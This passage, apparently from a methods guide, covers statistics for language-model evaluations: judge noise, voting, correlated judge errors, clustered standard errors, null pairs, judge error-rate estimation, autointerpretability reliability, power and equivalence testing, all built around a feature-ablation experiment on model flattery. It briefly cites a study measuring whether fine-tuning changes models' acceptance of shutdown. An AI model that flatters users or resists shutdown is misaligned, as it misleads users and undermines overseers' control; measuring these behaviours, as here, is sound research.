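Liu shows that two calls per response, on a set with known answers, provide substantial evidence about whether voting can help. A three-way vote can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which the two calls disagree. It is guaranteed to improve accuracy if pairs with exactly one correct call are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong calls. This guarantee holds for the judge with independent errors, where these rates are 37.5% and 6.25%, but not for the judge that struggles with a third of the responses, where they are 21.5% and 14.25%.

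Liu tested voting across repeated calls on yes/no questions about pairs of sentences. In one setting, two calls to Qwen 2.5 7B disagreed on only about 0.6% of the items, which limited the possible gain from three votes to about half a percentage point. In another, three votes by Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points over a single call. That setting used a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. On one set of questions, raising Llama's temperature increased the gain from voting but also lowered the accuracy of a single call, so some of the gain may only recover accuracy lost to the added randomness.

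Lowering the temperature makes a judge's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Prediction noise, which can be reduced by averaging repeated answers, dominated at 0.8, while data noise dominated at 0.2. The total was about the same, so the lower temperature had mostly converted prediction noise into data noise, which averaging repeated answers does not reduce.

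Real judges make both kinds of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict, but the rate varied by pair. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 pairs and the other did so on 10, while both had rates above 20% on 8 pairs. It took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's 50-call majority. That is a good estimate of how many calls it takes to find the verdict a judge gives most often, but that verdict may be wrong.

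*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found position bias in judges that were highly consistent across repeated runs. Of the 21 judges tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. Yet when each pair was shown in both orders, the share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 and 12.5 points away from an even split, respectively. Consistency does not rule out such bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer on all twelve calls for each of 30 questions, so voting could not change its answers. Across the study's four models, three-call voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

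Repeated calls to a model do not always produce new samples. For the preprint *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) planned three runs of every judgement but at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical. The service that passed requests to the models had been storing earlier replies and returning them. Anand noticed because the replies also carried the same identifiers. Anyone who treated these repeats as new samples would have estimated the call noise as zero.

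Persistent errors are most dangerous when an analyst counts every call as a separate observation. With five identical labels for each of 200 responses, she would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points when the true standard error is 5 points. If ablation had no effect, she would report a significant result in about 38% of experiments. She should first average the calls for each response, then calculate the standard error from the responses, or from the prompts if each prompt has several responses.

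### Adding different judges

If one judge keeps making the same mistakes, another judge may not share them. Anand's preprint measures how much this matters for comparisons between AI systems, using 350,000 judgements. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions) from 0 to 5 on questions from several benchmarks. In Anand's model, the error variance of a system's average score, relative to the other systems, is

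$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\left(\sigma_{sij}^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r}\right),$$

where $s$ stands for systems, $i$ for items (the questions), $j$ for judges and $r$ for repeated runs. The system-by-judge term $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$ is large when some judges like a particular system more than other judges do. It corresponds to the verifier term in the flattery experiment, and adding items does not reduce it.

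With a single judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the average scores (here, the share of their variance that comes from differences between systems, as the panel of judges sees them) cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, this ceiling was 0.600. Going from 30 items to 80 reduced the difference needed for significance only from 0.63 to 0.54 points. If items had been the only source of error, it would have fallen to about 0.39.

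The ceiling depends heavily on which judges are included. Anand's nine included an old model, a deliberately weak one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different service. With only the six current models, the MT-Bench ceiling rose to 0.798 (interval 0.68 to 0.87), and the ceilings for the other three question sets were between 0.829 and 0.929. So a single modern judge is often adequate for ranking systems that differ as widely as these 42. Two arms of an ablation are much more alike. Judges may disagree less about them, but the effect is also smaller. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores.

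Anand also tested whether system-by-judge variance is divided by the number of judges. Averaging judges in groups of two and three left 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted variance. For a fixed number of calls, the best designs in the preprint always used more items and more judges, with a single run each.

Messing reaches a similar conclusion for a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Grading 141 items with three judges and three wordings of the instructions reduced the standard error of the score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using five wordings and eight repeated runs reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Differences in strictness between judges add to the error in the score but cancel when two arms are compared, so extra judges will usually help less in an ablation experiment.

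Relying on one judge also makes confidence intervals misleading. In simulated comparisons of chatbot answers, Messing tried to estimate the average verdict of three judges under five wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons per sample. With 2,000, the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one particular judge's answer.

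### Errors that judges share

Dividing the verifier term by $v$ assumes that the judges are independent, and they are not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of different judges and converted it to an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. They still had the highest majority-vote accuracy on that benchmark, 93.3%, ahead of a mixed panel of eleven with an effective size of 3.8, so a larger effective size isn't enough reason to prefer worse judges.

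The correlation does rule out treating ten verdicts on one item as ten observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, doing so produced a significant result where an analysis with one observation per item did not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different models also share errors. Three language-model judges assessed 84 cases that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

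Shared errors also affect how to interpret Anand's ceilings. A panel scores as reliable when its judges agree, but they can agree because they all make the same mistake. The six current judges came from only two companies. On a set of summaries that human experts had also graded, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and the last few enlargements of the design did not improve it.

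### Asking which response is better

Anand found that changing the question helped more than adding judges. Four judges saw a system's answer next to a fixed model's answer and chose the better one, instead of scoring one response at a time. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). This part of the preprint had only 11 systems in its final analysis, but even the bottom of the interval is above the single-response ceilings on all four sets of questions. The equivalent in the flattery experiment would be to show the judge the normal and ablated replies to the same prompt and ask which one flatters the user more.

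A forced choice can make a small difference between answers look decisive. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner between two answers whose average scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10 when the judges graded them separately. The share of wins over many prompts is therefore a better measure than individual verdicts.

The order of the two responses also affects the verdict. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and up to 25 points more often in the worst case. Asking again in the same order would reproduce this advantage. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels it. But if the judge mistakes warmth for flattery, it will pick the warmer reply as the more flattering one in both orders, so swapping them will not remove that error.

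## Estimating how noisy a verifier is

Nobody had to measure the judge's error rates in the flattery experiment, because they were invented. With a real judge, the researcher has to estimate the noise from her own data. A workable procedure is:

1. Have the judge grade the same responses a second time.
2. Run both arms on the same prompts.
3. Calculate the standard error from the difference on each prompt.
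4. Check the standard error by resampling whole prompts.
5. Compare two runs of the same model, where the true difference is zero, and see whether the gaps are as large as the standard error predicts.

None of these steps reveals how often the judge is wrong. For that she needs responses with trusted labels.

### Grading the same responses twice

Grading the same responses a second time isolates the call noise. If the judge flags a response with probability $q$, a single verdict on it has variance $q(1-q)$, and two verdicts disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. So the variance that call noise adds to a verdict is half the rate at which the two rounds disagree.

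Verdicts in the flattery experiment have a total variance of about 0.25. If the two rounds disagree on 10% of responses, call noise contributes 0.05, a fifth of the total, and even unlimited calls per response would reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 4.5. If the rounds disagree on 37.5% of responses, call noise makes up three quarters of the variance, and extra calls are worth considering.

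Sometimes she can remove call noise without extra calls. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives the correct answer, instead of sampling an answer. The same method works for a judge that answers "yes" or "no" without reasoning first, if she can see its probabilities.

The judge may not be the main source of noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether fine-tuning changed how models behave, for example whether they accept being shut down. Most of the noise came from variability in the models' behavior, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

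### Standard errors from per-prompt differences

With both arms on the same $n$ prompts, the researcher averages the verdicts on each prompt within each arm and subtracts one average from the other. Call the result $D_i$ for prompt $i$, and $\bar D$ its mean over all prompts. The paired standard error, in Miller's formula, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (D_i - \bar D)^2}.$$

She doesn't need separate estimates of the prompt, response and call noise, because all three contribute to the spread of the $D_i$. If she used only one judge, that spread doesn't include disagreement between judges.

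A common mistake is to treat every response as an independent observation. Suppose she had used 20 prompts with 10 responses each, which gives the same 200 responses per arm. Verdicts on the same prompt will resemble each other, because some prompts draw more flattery than others and because the judge finds some topics harder. If their correlation $\rho$ is 0.3, the variance of an arm's average grows by what survey statisticians call the design effect,

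$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7,$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt. The 200 responses carry as much information as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent ones. If the two arms used different prompts, the standard error of the gap would be 9.6 points instead of 5. An analyst who assumed 5 would find a significant result in about 31% of experiments with no effect.

Pairing the arms by prompt changes this calculation, because prompt effects shared by both arms cancel. If $r$ is the correlation, across prompts, between the underlying rates in the two arms, the factor of 3.7 becomes $(1-\rho) + m\rho(1-r)$.

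| Correlation between arms, $r$ | Factor | Equivalent independent responses per arm | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different prompts) | 3.7 | 54 | 9.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 91 | 7.4 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 200 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 0.7 | 286 | 4.2 points |

Clustering adds no noise to the estimate if ablation shifts every prompt's rate by the same amount, but most of the added noise remains if ablation changes which prompts draw flattery. The formula based on $D_i$ accounts for both cases, so the researcher doesn't have to know which one applies.

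The prompts can be related too, for example when she writes several from one template. Miller's clustered formula handles this by adding up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

The correction can be large. MGSM asks 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages. Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's MGSM score was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, cites the threefold figure as the effect of ignoring repeated answers to one question, but in Miller's data it comes from questions that share a passage.

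A researcher who ablates several features has more than two arms to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits all arms in one model that treats questions, or clusters of questions, as random effects. The model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates when there are two arms. If there are more, the researcher also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

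### Resampling prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The researcher draws 20 prompts at random from her 20, with replacement, so some usually appear more than once and others not at all. She includes all the responses to each drawn prompt from both arms, recalculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these gaps is her 95% interval. If she drew individual responses instead, she would again be assuming that the responses are independent.

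Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain difference between averages, because the formulas serve the same purpose. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a correlation between two sets of feature scores.

She should resample the units she sampled independently. Two of Kaplan's test sets have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question, and the analysis resamples the 30 questions instead of the 180 paraphrases. Similarly, someone testing a probe on every token in a set of responses should resample the responses, or the prompts that produced them.

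Resampling works badly when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each template for a school mathematics problem into many variants. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so the share containing the true score (their coverage) fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling templates raised coverage to 93% with 20 templates but only 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and none with one, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

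Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated samples, this restored coverage to 93–98% for the mathematics problems and 94–95% for the programming tasks. The earlier results must come from similar material, since $\rho$ was 0.74 for templates and 0.037 for repositories.

A good fit doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. Qiu also grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a $\rho$ of 0.40, although the problems in a group shared only their type. The ordinary intervals were wide enough when the mix of types was held fixed.

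### Null pairs

In a null pair, the researcher runs the normal model twice on the same prompts and analyses the second run as if it were the ablated arm. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The second run needs fresh responses, because regrading the old ones would test only how much the verifier's grades vary between calls on the same response.

A single null pair is a weak check, because even with a correct standard error, one in twenty will look significant. With several pairs, she can divide each gap by its predicted standard error. The standard deviation of the results should be close to 1. For 20 independent null pairs, anything from about 0.7 to 1.3 is compatible with a correct standard error.

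A larger value means the analysis missed some dependence or something changed between the runs, such as the version of the judge. A smaller value can also indicate a mistake. In the example with 20 prompts, an analyst who ignored the pairing would predict a standard error of 5 points, but the null pairs vary by only 4.2. If the gaps are all exactly zero, the second run may be a stored copy of the first.

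Kaplan reports that two samples of the same model showed no difference, as expected. Studies of behavioural changes in models rarely include such checks. The closest published counterpart Kaplan found compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and recorded how often a version gave a different answer when asked again (2.8% and 7.0%).

Ablation may work on some prompts and not on others, which makes the real comparison noisier than any comparison of the normal model with itself. Null pairs leave out this variation, so the researcher should use them to check her method but take the standard error for the real comparison from its own $D_i$. Null pairs also can't show whether the judge treats ablated text differently, because neither run contains any.

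### When the normal approximation fails

An interval of two standard errors on either side of an estimate assumes that the estimate would be roughly normally distributed across repeated experiments. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but the assumption can fail for small ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse.

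The problem is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a judge is right on 19 of 20 labelled responses, the normal interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 76% to 99%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For the Bayesian interval, the analyst treats all accuracies as equally likely before seeing the data. After $s$ correct and $f$ wrong answers, this gives a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution for the accuracy, and the interval is its middle 95%. To compare two independent arms, she draws many values from each arm's distribution and subtracts them in pairs.

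Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap also produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the uniform distribution those methods assumed. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

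This is not a problem for the flattery experiment, which has 200 independent responses per arm and rates near 50%. When the responses come from 20 prompts, the relevant sample size is 20, however many responses each prompt has. The usual adjustment is to take the multiplier from the t distribution, which raises it from 1.96 to 2.09.

### Estimating J from trusted labels

To estimate J, the researcher collects responses with labels that she trusts, usually from human graders. She counts how many of the $n_1$ flattering ones the judge flags and how many of the $n_0$ honest ones it clears. The standard error of J is

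$$SE(\hat J) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{n_0}}.$$

With 100 labels per class and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, the standard error of J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.061, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. A measured gap of 5 points could then reflect a true effect of 8 to 13 points, before accounting for sampling error in the gap itself. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 580 labels per class.

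*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calls for intervals that include both the uncertainty from the test responses and the uncertainty from the labelled set. When J is well above zero, the squared relative errors roughly add. With $D$ for the measured gap and $\Delta = D/J$ for the corrected one,

$$\left(\frac{SE(\hat\Delta)}{\hat\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{SE(D)}{D}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{SE(\hat J)}{\hat J}\right)^2.$$

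For an average result in the flattery experiment, the terms on the right are 1 and 0.015. Uncertainty about J raises the standard error of the corrected effect only from 10.0 points to 10.1, so buying more labels would be a waste. If a larger experiment had measured the 5-point gap with a standard error of 1 point, uncertainty about J would raise the corrected standard error from 2.0 points to 2.3. Labels matter more when the experiment is precise, particularly for a bounded null, which depends on how large the true effect could be.

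She should label a random sample of responses. If she instead labels 100 that the judge flagged and 100 that it cleared, as she might especially when flattery is rare, she should weight the two groups by how common they are among all responses. Suppose that 10% of replies are flattering and the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. Without the weighting, the judge would seem to have a sensitivity of about 0.87 and a specificity of about 0.56.

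Error rates can differ between arms, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the difference in J with its own interval. With 100 labels per class in each arm, that interval is about ±0.17. A check of this size would usually miss a difference of 0.1, so a nonsignificant result does not justify assuming that the judge's error rates are the same in both arms.

### How repeatable are autointerpretability scores?

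Autointerpretability scores are noisy because they depend on a language model that writes the description, another that scores it, and the texts shown to both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured noise from these sources on sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using 100 to 267 features per experiment.

It compared simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity. Guessing scores 0 on simulation, which is measured as a correlation, and 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the feature is most active on the texts that express it clearly.

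The experiments varied one choice at a time: the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the ten example texts (five random draws from the 100 texts that most activated the feature), the model that wrote the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording (the original and three paraphrases). A separate experiment compared three autoencoder architectures.

The main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

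$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

This is the same kind of quantity as the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts on one prompt. A high value is desirable here because a feature's score should repeat, whereas a high $\rho$ was a problem because the responses repeated each other. The paper counts values below 0.5 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

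| Choice varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 [−0.02, 0.09] | 0.15 [0.09, 0.21] | 0.08 [0.01, 0.15] | 0.12 [0.06, 0.19] |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 [0.08, 0.23] | 0.41 [0.27, 0.53] | 0.02 [−0.09, 0.12] | 0.11 [0.03, 0.19] |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 [−0.07, 0.04] | 0.18 [0.13, 0.23] | 0.35 [0.28, 0.41] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.04] |
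| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 [−0.09, −0.01] | 0.07 [0.01, 0.13] | 0.16 [0.08, 0.23] | −0.08 [−0.11, −0.05] |
| Describing model | Pythia | 0.57 [0.36, 0.73] | 0.75 [0.59, 0.85] | 0.30 [−0.13, 0.65] | 0.48 [0.32, 0.63] |
| Describing model | Apertus | 0.44 [0.25, 0.62] | 0.85 [0.80, 0.89] | 0.13 [−0.13, 0.37] | 0.29 [0.14, 0.44] |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 [0.78, 0.93] | 0.82 [0.70, 0.90] | 0.24 [0.03, 0.50] | 0.65 [0.52, 0.75] |
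| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 [0.89, 0.96] | 0.93 [0.89, 0.95] | 0.27 [0.11, 0.43] | 0.85 [0.79, 0.90] |

Rewording a description hardly affects its simulation or detection score, but drawing new examples changes the scores so much that almost nothing in them stays stable across draws. One Pythia feature received nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Most of that range must come from the texts used for scoring.

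The paper also divides the variance among the sources. Architecture accounts for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in the other seven combinations of score and model. The draw is the largest source for simulation (50% on Pythia, 47% on Apertus) and purity (63% and 62%). The corpus is the largest for detection (60% and 46%) and for fuzzing on Pythia (48%), while the wording is the largest for fuzzing on Apertus (57%). The shares for each score add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the differences between features. They also depend on how widely the experimenters varied each choice. The four corpora, which include computer code, differ more than the three autoencoders do, and a more unusual architecture could have had a larger share.

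#### Stable averages and unstable rankings

An average over many features can be steady while the individual scores are not. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the top ten features in one draw had, on average, fewer than one in common with the top ten in another. The top tens from two wordings of the same descriptions had about nine in common. The top ten may change between draws partly because detection scores are coarse. In the paper's examples they move in steps of 0.05, about the size of the standard deviation between features, so many features probably tie. A researcher who picks the top ten for a steering experiment is then choosing largely by chance.

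Simulation is a partial exception because even its averages moved, ranging from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws on Pythia. If every feature's examples had varied independently, an average over 239 features would have moved by only about 0.02. The five averages also fell in the same order on both models, so something about each draw seems to have affected all features alike. The largest gap between architectures on Pythia was 0.15, so if two papers each scored one of the architectures on a different draw, the difference between draws could reverse it. A naive standard error, with about 250 features per architecture, would be around 0.03 and would make the gap look decisive.

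#### Differences between corpora may be real

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, as the paper acknowledges. A feature that responds to programming syntax should score differently on GitHub code and on Wikipedia, and that difference would reflect the feature rather than an error in the score. But the paper also finds that scores disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Specialisation therefore probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the rest is noise.

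The researcher could estimate the noise with a null pair, by scoring the same features on two separate samples of the Pile. They could then score the features on the Pile and Wikipedia, and attribute to the corpus only the disagreement beyond that between the two Pile samples. The existing experiment on draws doesn't quite provide this baseline, because it picks ten examples at random from the top 100, while the corpus experiment always uses the top ten.

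The experiments also used only Gemini Flash for scoring and covered only one layer of each model. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases too, which could have made wording seem less important than it is. However, simulation and detection remained stable in a smaller test with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini.

The paper recommends repeating the scoring over several random draws before interpreting any difference. Averaging over $k$ independent draws raises the reliability to

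$$\frac{k \times ICC}{1 + (k-1) \times ICC}.$$

Detection on Pythia would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Simulation would need about 80, even at the upper end of the interval.

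## Which effect sizes a result can reveal or rule out

With a standard error, the researcher can calculate how large an effect her experiment could reliably have detected and how large an effect its result rules out. These sizes can differ. In the flattery experiment, a real 20-point effect would reach significance only about half the time, but a measured gap of exactly zero would still have ruled out an effect of that size.

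### The minimum detectable effect

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore

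$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE.$$

The 80% is a convention. For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24.

The flattery experiment has a standard error of 5 points, so its minimum detectable effect is 14 measured points. Dividing by the judge's J of 0.5 gives 28 points of real flattery. The normal model flatters in 50% of its replies, so the experiment could reliably detect only a feature responsible for more than half of those flattering replies. The feature's true effect is 10 points, and the experiment's power to detect it is about 17%.

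Dependence between responses makes this worse. With 20 prompts, 10 responses to each and different prompts in the two arms, the standard error was 9.6 points. The minimum detectable effect is then 27 measured points, or 54 real ones, which is larger than the effect of removing all the flattery.

To find the number of responses per arm that gives 80% power for a true effect $\Delta$, she sets the expected gap $J\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solves for $n$:

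$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{J^2 \Delta^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates that the judge reports in the two arms. When these rates are near 50%, the numerator hardly depends on the judge, so the cost grows as $1/J^2$. The table gives the cost of detecting the 10-point effect with judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Judge's J | Responses per arm for 80% power |
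|---|---|
| 1.0 | 384 |
| 0.9 | 476 |
| 0.7 | 792 |
| 0.5 | 1,560 |
| 0.3 | 4,350 |
| 0.1 | 39,200 |

With a J of zero, no number of responses is enough.

If the judge's errors are independent across calls, averaging five calls per response cuts the responses needed per arm from 1,560 to about 620, but increases the judge calls per arm from 1,560 to 3,100.

The $1/J^2$ rule is too optimistic for rare behaviour. Suppose a model flatters in 5% of its replies and ablation halves this. Detecting the drop with a perfect judge would take about 900 responses per arm. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, the rule gives 3,600, but the formula gives about 19,700. Most of that judge's flags are false positives, which add variance but no information about the effect.

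Low statistical power was common in natural language processing experiments long before researchers used language models as judges. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) analysed published comparisons and found that several tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, had test sets too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing models. Typical studies with human raters were also too small to detect small differences between models. Power was higher in machine translation, where a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches a reference.

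### Power calculated from the observed effect

In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call it "fundamentally flawed" to interpret a result using "observed power", the power an experiment had to detect the effect it observed. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) describe the common conception among biologists that high observed power makes a nonsignificant result trustworthy, because the test would have caught a real effect.

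Observed power depends only on how many standard errors the estimate lies from zero. The p-value depends on the same number, so observed power is simply a transformation of the p-value, as the University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* puts it. These are some possible results of the flattery experiment:

| Measured gap | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.84 | 5% |
| 5 points | 0.32 | 17% |
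| 9 points | 0.07 | 44% |
| 9.8 points | 0.05 | 50% |

A nonsignificant result always has an observed power below about 50%, so a null result never comes with high observed power. Observed power also rises with the observed gap, so treating higher power as stronger support for the null gets the ranking backwards: a gap of 9 points would support the null better than a gap of 1 point.

The true power of the flattery experiment is also 17%, but calculating it requires the true effect, which a real researcher would not know. If she measured a gap of 5 points, her 95% interval would run from −5 to 15, and the power could be anywhere from 5% to 85% depending on where in that range the true gap lay.

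Some statisticians think the criticism has been applied too broadly. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that calculating a single test's power from its own estimate is often uninformative, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey as proof that power calculations from observed effects are always a fallacy. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) adds that researchers shouldn't treat power analysis as always desirable before the data arrive and always suspect afterwards. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend design calculations both before and after data collection.

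In a power calculation, the source of the effect size matters more than when she does the calculation. After the experiment, she can reasonably calculate its power to detect a 10-point drop if she chose 10 points because a drop of that size would matter, but calculating its power to detect whatever gap it happened to show is circular. To interpret the result itself, she should use the confidence interval, as Colegrave and Ruxton recommend.

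### Exaggerated and reversed effects

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the flattery experiment, they overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.5 on average. *Beyond Power Calculations* calls this factor the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. A type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. As the true effect gets smaller, the exaggeration grows and sign errors become more likely. The table uses the same judge and 200 responses per arm for every effect size.

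| True effect | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 28% | 12 |
| 5 points | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 10 points | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 20 points | 52% | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 28 points | 80% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |

Every significant estimate is at least 9.8 measured points in size, or almost 20 points of real flattery, whatever the true effect is. When the true effect is tiny, an estimate reaches that threshold only because of noise, which can push it in either direction.

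A researcher who plans a follow-up from an exaggerated estimate will again collect too few responses. Suppose she observes a significant gap of 12 points when the real gap is 5. If she plans for a 12-point gap, the formula gives about 264 responses per arm for 80% power, but her power to detect the real gap would be about 21%. University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* explains that researchers often overestimate effect sizes in power calculations and then collect noisy data.

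To use the table on a real experiment, she needs a plausible true effect size from another source, such as larger experiments on similar features. If nobody has removed more than 5 points of flattery by ablating a single feature, she should assume that a corrected estimate of 25 points is mostly luck.

### Two one-sided tests

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. To support a bounded null, she has to assume instead that the effect is at least as large as her margin $m$ and try to reject that.

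The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test tries to reject the claim that the effect is $m$ or more, and the other tries to reject the claim that it is $-m$ or less. With a 5% error rate for each, she can claim equivalence if

$$\frac{m - \hat\Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat\Delta + m}{SE} > 1.645.$$

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, $\hat\Delta \pm 1.645 \times SE$, lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The overall error rate is still 5%, since a true effect cannot be both below $-m$ and above $m$. The earlier definition of a bounded null is slightly stricter because it requires the 95% interval to fit within the same limits.

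For an average result in the flattery experiment, the 90% interval runs from about −3 to 13 measured points, or about −6 to 26 points of real flattery. Showing that the effect is equivalent to zero would require a margin of more than 26 points, about half of all the flattery, so the result is unresolved for any sensible margin.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this to claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless" compared with the original. Testing such a claim with TOST requires a minimum sample size.

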